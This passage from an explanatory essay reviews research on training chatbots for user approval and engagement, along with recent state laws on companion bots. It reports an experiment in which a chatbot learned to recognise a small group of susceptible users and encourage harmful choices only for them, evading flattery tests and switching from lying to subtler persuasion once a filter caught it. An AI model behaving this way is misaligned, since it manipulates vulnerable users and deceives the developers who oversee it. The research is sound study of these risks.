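The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible in this way. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, giving everyone else sensible advice.

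A simplified example shows why a small group of susceptible users is enough to affect what a chatbot learns. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and give 1 for encouragement and 0 for good advice, while other users do the reverse. A chatbot that always gives good advice gets an average reward of 0.98, and one that always encourages gets 0.02. A chatbot that tells the two groups apart and gives each the response it prefers gets 1. Training therefore rewards telling users apart, but a developer who watches the average sees a gain of only 0.02 over always giving good advice.

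Standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not detect the change. Adding safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying and began to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather.

This experiment is direct evidence about the reward, since the researchers changed the chatbot only by training it on approval. But no real people took part, and the descriptions of susceptible users often hinted that they were gullible. Williams and colleagues report that the result held without explicit hints. The experiment shows that approval can teach a chatbot to exploit a minority of users, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real products.

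### When people like a chatbot less but want it more

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested the effects of a chatbot's eagerness to form a relationship with the user, a trait that approval tends to reward. A more eager chatbot might joke, express emotion or confide in the user. The researchers varied this trait in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its internal activations. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a version, and participants chatted with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

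In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People's sadness at the end of conversations grew over the sessions, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. These versions also raised people's interest in having an AI companion in future by about 6 points.

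About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, one more person showed this pattern.

The month of chatting brought no detectable benefit. The relationship-seeking and colder versions led to the same average emotional health, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations, and to no significant difference in social health.

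The researchers didn't train any version on a reward, but their results suggest that a reward model fitted to first impressions would overstate the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold. Asking for approval later wouldn't reverse the preference, because people still found the warmer versions more engaging after 20 sessions. The most appealing version was moderately warm, and somewhat warmer than the typical model released in 2025, so training on approval could make current chatbots warmer.

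A defender of engagement could reply that people in the same trial enjoyed the warmer chatbot more and that it didn't measurably damage their health. A longer trial might not settle whether growing attachment is a harm in itself, because that disagreement is about values.

### Loneliness and heavy use

We can learn about the effects of using chatbots from other studies, but much less about how to reward them. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), an earlier paper by De Freitas and colleagues, compared ways of spending 15 minutes. Average loneliness scores fell from 33.5 to 26.8 after a chat with an AI companion and from 38.4 to 31.3 after a chat with another person. Watching YouTube made no significant difference, and doing nothing raised the score from 41.2 to 46.1. The groups were small, with 54 people chatting with the AI companion and 46 with another person.

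The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) concludes that companions temporarily relieve loneliness, including in a week-long experiment. It also cites a study in which daily texting with a companion helped less than texting with a randomly assigned human peer, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. These results support the case for companions and suggest that a conversation can be both engaging and good for the user, but none of them compares one reward with another.

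In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. Most heavy users of voice chat rarely or never showed signs of emotional use, such as affection or dependence, but a small group showed them in more than half of their conversations.

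The two organisations also ran a randomised trial, which *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. The 981 people who completed it used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation.

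People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after allowing for their earlier scores. But participants chose how much time to spend, so loneliness during the month may have led them to use it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. It therefore doesn't show that rewarding engagement makes people lonely. The same caution applies to *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which followed users over time and linked sustained use of companions to slightly lower well-being.

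The comparison of voices comes closer to testing the effect of design. People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. Among people who spent the same amount of time, users of the engaging voice were less emotionally dependent than users of text. But holding time constant leaves out any harm from the extra minutes that an engagement reward would be meant to produce.

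### What a reward for long-term interest would need

A developer who wants to reward users' considered interest has to find out what happened after the conversation. Anderson and colleagues suggest asking volunteers days or weeks later whether they regret a decision, see their problem more clearly or have made progress towards their own stated goals. Researchers could add established questionnaires on life satisfaction.

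Answers to follow-up surveys arrive slowly. Meta produced a new version of its social chatbot about once a month, so the results of a one-month follow-up on one version would arrive when the next was ready. The answers are also sparse. Someone who has 20 conversations of 15 replies each and then fills in one survey gives a single number for 300 replies, while Chai's retry button gives a label for every reply. The people who answer may also differ from those who ignore the survey.

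Many things besides a chatbot's replies affect a person's emotional health over a month. Kirk and colleagues had about 1,800 people complete four weeks of their study, and could still measure a difference in emotional health only to within 0.05 standard deviations. A single reply would almost always have a smaller effect than that.

Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to get a more frequent signal. The one that takes the fewest resources is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user consider another person's point of view. Researchers would have to check that the criteria in this rubric predict real outcomes. The one that takes the most resources is to compare whole series of conversations by how they turned out.

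In between, a model can learn to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. If Φ(*s*) is its prediction at point *s*, each reply earns the change in the prediction on top of its ordinary reward:

$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Suppose a user describes a quarrel with a sister, and the predicted chance of a good outcome, Φ, rises from 0.50 to 0.65 when the chatbot asks whether they have spoken since. The question immediately earns an extra 0.15. Over the whole conversation, the intermediate predictions cancel out, and if the designer sets Φ to zero at the end, the total is the ordinary reward minus the starting value of Φ, which the chatbot can't influence. The best policy is therefore the same as with the ordinary reward alone, even if the predictions are poor.

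This protection depends on collecting the real outcome and including it in the ordinary reward. A developer who saved money by dropping the surveys and rewarding the final prediction would be left with a learned reward whose errors the chatbot could exploit. The formula also doesn't define a good outcome.

### Who decides what is good for the user?

A developer who rewards good outcomes has to decide what counts as good, which can lead to paternalism. For example, a reward for social contact could teach the chatbot to keep suggesting clubs to someone who only wants to enjoy an hour of role-play each evening. OpenAI's statement says that ChatGPT shouldn't answer a question such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" but should help the user think it through. Many people would welcome that, but some will have thought it through already and want an opinion.

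Basing the reward on users' own goals reduces the problem, but those goals can conflict. For example, a user might ask the chatbot in the morning to end chats at eleven, then ask it at night to keep going. The developer has to decide which request to reward the chatbot for following.

Anderson and colleagues propose an optional mode that serves users' long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the chatbot carries out requests, thinks along with them or challenges them as a coach would. The chatbot would briefly explain its disagreements, and users could overrule it or switch the mode off. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. An optional mode may also miss the people who most need it, since someone who wants constant reassurance has little reason to choose to be challenged.

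They don't think product design alone is enough, because a chatbot trained on approval would keep working against the features around it. A break reminder, for example, interrupts a long session but doesn't change which replies training has made more likely.

### Laws on engagement-seeking design

Lawmakers have begun to restrict some behaviour that an engagement reward can encourage, mainly for children. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that the American state laws passed by September mostly cover disclosure, protection of minors, crises and false claims to be a licensed professional.

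New York went further on 28 October 2026 with a law that bars companies from offering twelve categories of chatbot features to minors or to anyone whose age they haven't checked, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). The state can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Brinsa (2026) reports in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that the categories include simulated emotions and flattery. In a memo, the law's sponsor objects to chatbots that act sad when young users leave, making them feel guilty enough to stay.

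In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written before New York acted, Ambrose (2026) argues that age checks and broad content restrictions would cut children off from useful tools without protecting them well. Ambrose instead prefers transparency, parental controls and narrow safeguards against documented harms.

New York's approach fits the view that adults can judge entertainment for themselves, since a company may still offer the restricted features to users it has confirmed are adults. It regulates what the chatbot does but lets the company choose the reward, so a company could keep rewarding long conversations and block the forbidden replies. Williams and colleagues' booking experiment suggests this is risky, because their chatbot found a subtler way to earn the same reward once a filter caught its lies.
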